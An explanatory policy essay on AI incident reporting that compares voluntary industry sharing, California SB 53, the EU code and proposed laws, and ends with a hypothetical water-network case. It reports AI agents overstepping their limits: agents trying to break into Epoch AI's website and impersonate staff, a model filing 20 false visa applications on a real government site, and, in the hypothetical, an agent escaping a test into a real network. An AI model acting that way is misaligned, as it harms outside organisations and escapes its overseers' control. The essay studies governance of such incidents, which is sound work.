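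The danger would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If an attack on a small water company costs $5 million, a model would have to make more than 200 such attacks foreseeable to meet the test on cost alone. The bill would also override some state laws, including some of California's. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so its position is consistent only if this bill is strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

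### How far industry can replace the law

Supporters of self-regulation can cite Neely (2026), who argues in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that industries build a safety record first and governments later turn what works into law. Insurers paid for Lloyd's Register to inspect ships and for Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices well before governments regulated either.

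He finds the same pattern in an October incident at Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation firm. The firm gave AI agents an impossible task, and they tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonate its staff. Both organisations published accounts of the incident, though no law required it. Within weeks, Epoch also proposed that testers get consent beforehand, watch the agents during the test and report fully afterwards, and a legislature could hardly have produced such specific advice as quickly.

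But the historical comparison is weaker than it looks. Insurers had a reason to fail unsafe products because they lost money when a ship sank or a house burned down. AI companies pay for only part of the harm their models cause, and they lose sales when they fail their own products. Neely also thinks each organisation was open because it knew the other would publish. There is no such pressure when the victim hasn't noticed the attack, and two of Anthropic's three victims in the earlier cases hadn't.

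Industry's ability to move quickly is a better reason to leave test methods to companies than to leave everything to them. Companies can revise a test as soon as a new model makes it too easy, while a legislature may take a year. But joint industry work can also be slow, and the FMF took twenty months to open its sharing channel. A law can also set a lasting duty, such as testing for dangerous cyber abilities, and let experts update the test methods.

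The first argument for binding rules is that the FMF has no sanctions. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may lose customers, but only if they find out and care. Industry can fairly reply that badly designed penalties don't help much either, as SB 53's $1 million limit suggests, but that is a reason to raise the penalty rather than do without one.

Industry has a harder time defending the gaps in the FMF's membership. xAI and the Chinese developers don't belong, whereas a law can cover every company that sells in its territory. Laws leave gaps too, though. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A Chinese company that publishes a model without doing business in California may also be beyond the state's reach.

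Companies can also withdraw their promises, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. This can be right when a promise rests on a mistake, and companies can act faster than legislatures. Lawmakers can also weaken a rule, but they have to do it in public, and the company that benefits can't make the decision alone. When a duty protects people outside the company, these safeguards are worth some loss of flexibility.

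### When confidentiality hides an incident

The best argument against new duties is still the Frontier Model Forum's warning that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The forum also points out that companies report different things when definitions are vague, and that a duty to report doesn't give an agency the staff to respond.

These are good reasons to define incidents carefully and hire people to read the reports, but weaker reasons to keep the definition as narrow as California's. Bonta counts 80 known AI incidents. A regulator that received all of them in one year would have received fewer than two a week.

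The European code also deals with the FMF's objection to early deadlines. It calls for a short first report, then updates, and a final report after the company has resolved the incident. A company can say within two days that its agent entered someone's network, even if the company doesn't yet know why.

Suppose A tells B through the FMF that one of its agents has entered a real water company's systems. The law could reasonably forbid a regulator from using that message to punish A, and free B from any duty to report A. But the protection should cover only the message. A would still have to report the intrusion from its own records, and a regulator could still demand those records.

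Confidentiality starts to hide incidents when A's use of the channel leaves a regulator knowing less than if the channel did not exist. That would happen if A could tell competitors about an incident instead of reporting it, if sending a log to the FMF put the original out of a regulator's reach, or if A could call any event a near miss and nobody could check. SB 53 offers some protection against this by requiring a system through which any member of the public can report a critical incident, and by protecting certain employees who disclose serious dangers. The November plan would extend the whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

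Companies have the most room for judgement over near misses. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice government form. When the form failed to load, the model used the real State Department website, and between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. It still needed to know that the model had submitted false applications, and Anthropic reported the incident. But a company could call such an incident a near miss.

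After that disclosure, the White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. The task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent. Lighter penalties make sense for companies that report promptly and completely, but they should not protect a company that knew about the danger for weeks and did nothing, and victims should still be able to sue.

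### One dangerous discovery under both systems

Suppose on 1 March 2027 Company A tests an unreleased model against its copy of the water company's network. The model takes over the network in six runs out of ten, twice Company A's limit. Company A's engineers already use the model to write software, and Company A plans to release it in June. The table shows who would learn of the result under voluntary sharing, under the laws in force in December 2026, and under the November California plan.

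| | Voluntary sharing | Laws in force | California plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company B | Within days, if A warns it | No right to a warning | No duty to warn B among the main proposals |
| California | If A decides to brief officials | In A's next summary of internal risks, usually within three months | From an independent evaluator with continuing access |
| European Commission | If A decides to brief it | By the release in Europe, if A follows the code | No change |
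| The public | When A chooses | In a safety report at release | In a safety report at release |
| Who can stop the model | A | A, or the Commission once the model is on the European market | California too, in an emergency |

Voluntary sharing is fastest if A is honest. By 5 March, B could be running the same test on its own model and adding safeguards. But if A says nothing and releases the model in June, the FMF can't stop it.

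Under SB 53, the discovery isn't a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt, so the 15-day deadline doesn't apply. California might read about the danger in A's next summary, but it couldn't order A to stop using the model. If A then broke its own framework by releasing the model, the attorney general could sue.

The California plan would put an evaluator inside A who might see the result in March. The result alone wouldn't justify an emergency shutdown, since a dangerous model behind working safeguards may pose no imminent threat. The minimum standards would matter more. Wiblin writes that A would have to prove it met them, and that a court could make this a condition of further development. A federal FRONTIER Act could also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers, including over a model that A used only internally.

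Now suppose that on 15 March an agent running on the model leaves a test and enters a real water company's network, but does no physical harm. SB 53 would probably still not require a report. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code would require A to tell the EU within five days. The California plan would give A 48 hours to tell the state. A should warn the water company the same day, along with B, whose agents may be running in the same kind of test. None of these rules would require A to warn B, so that warning would be voluntary.
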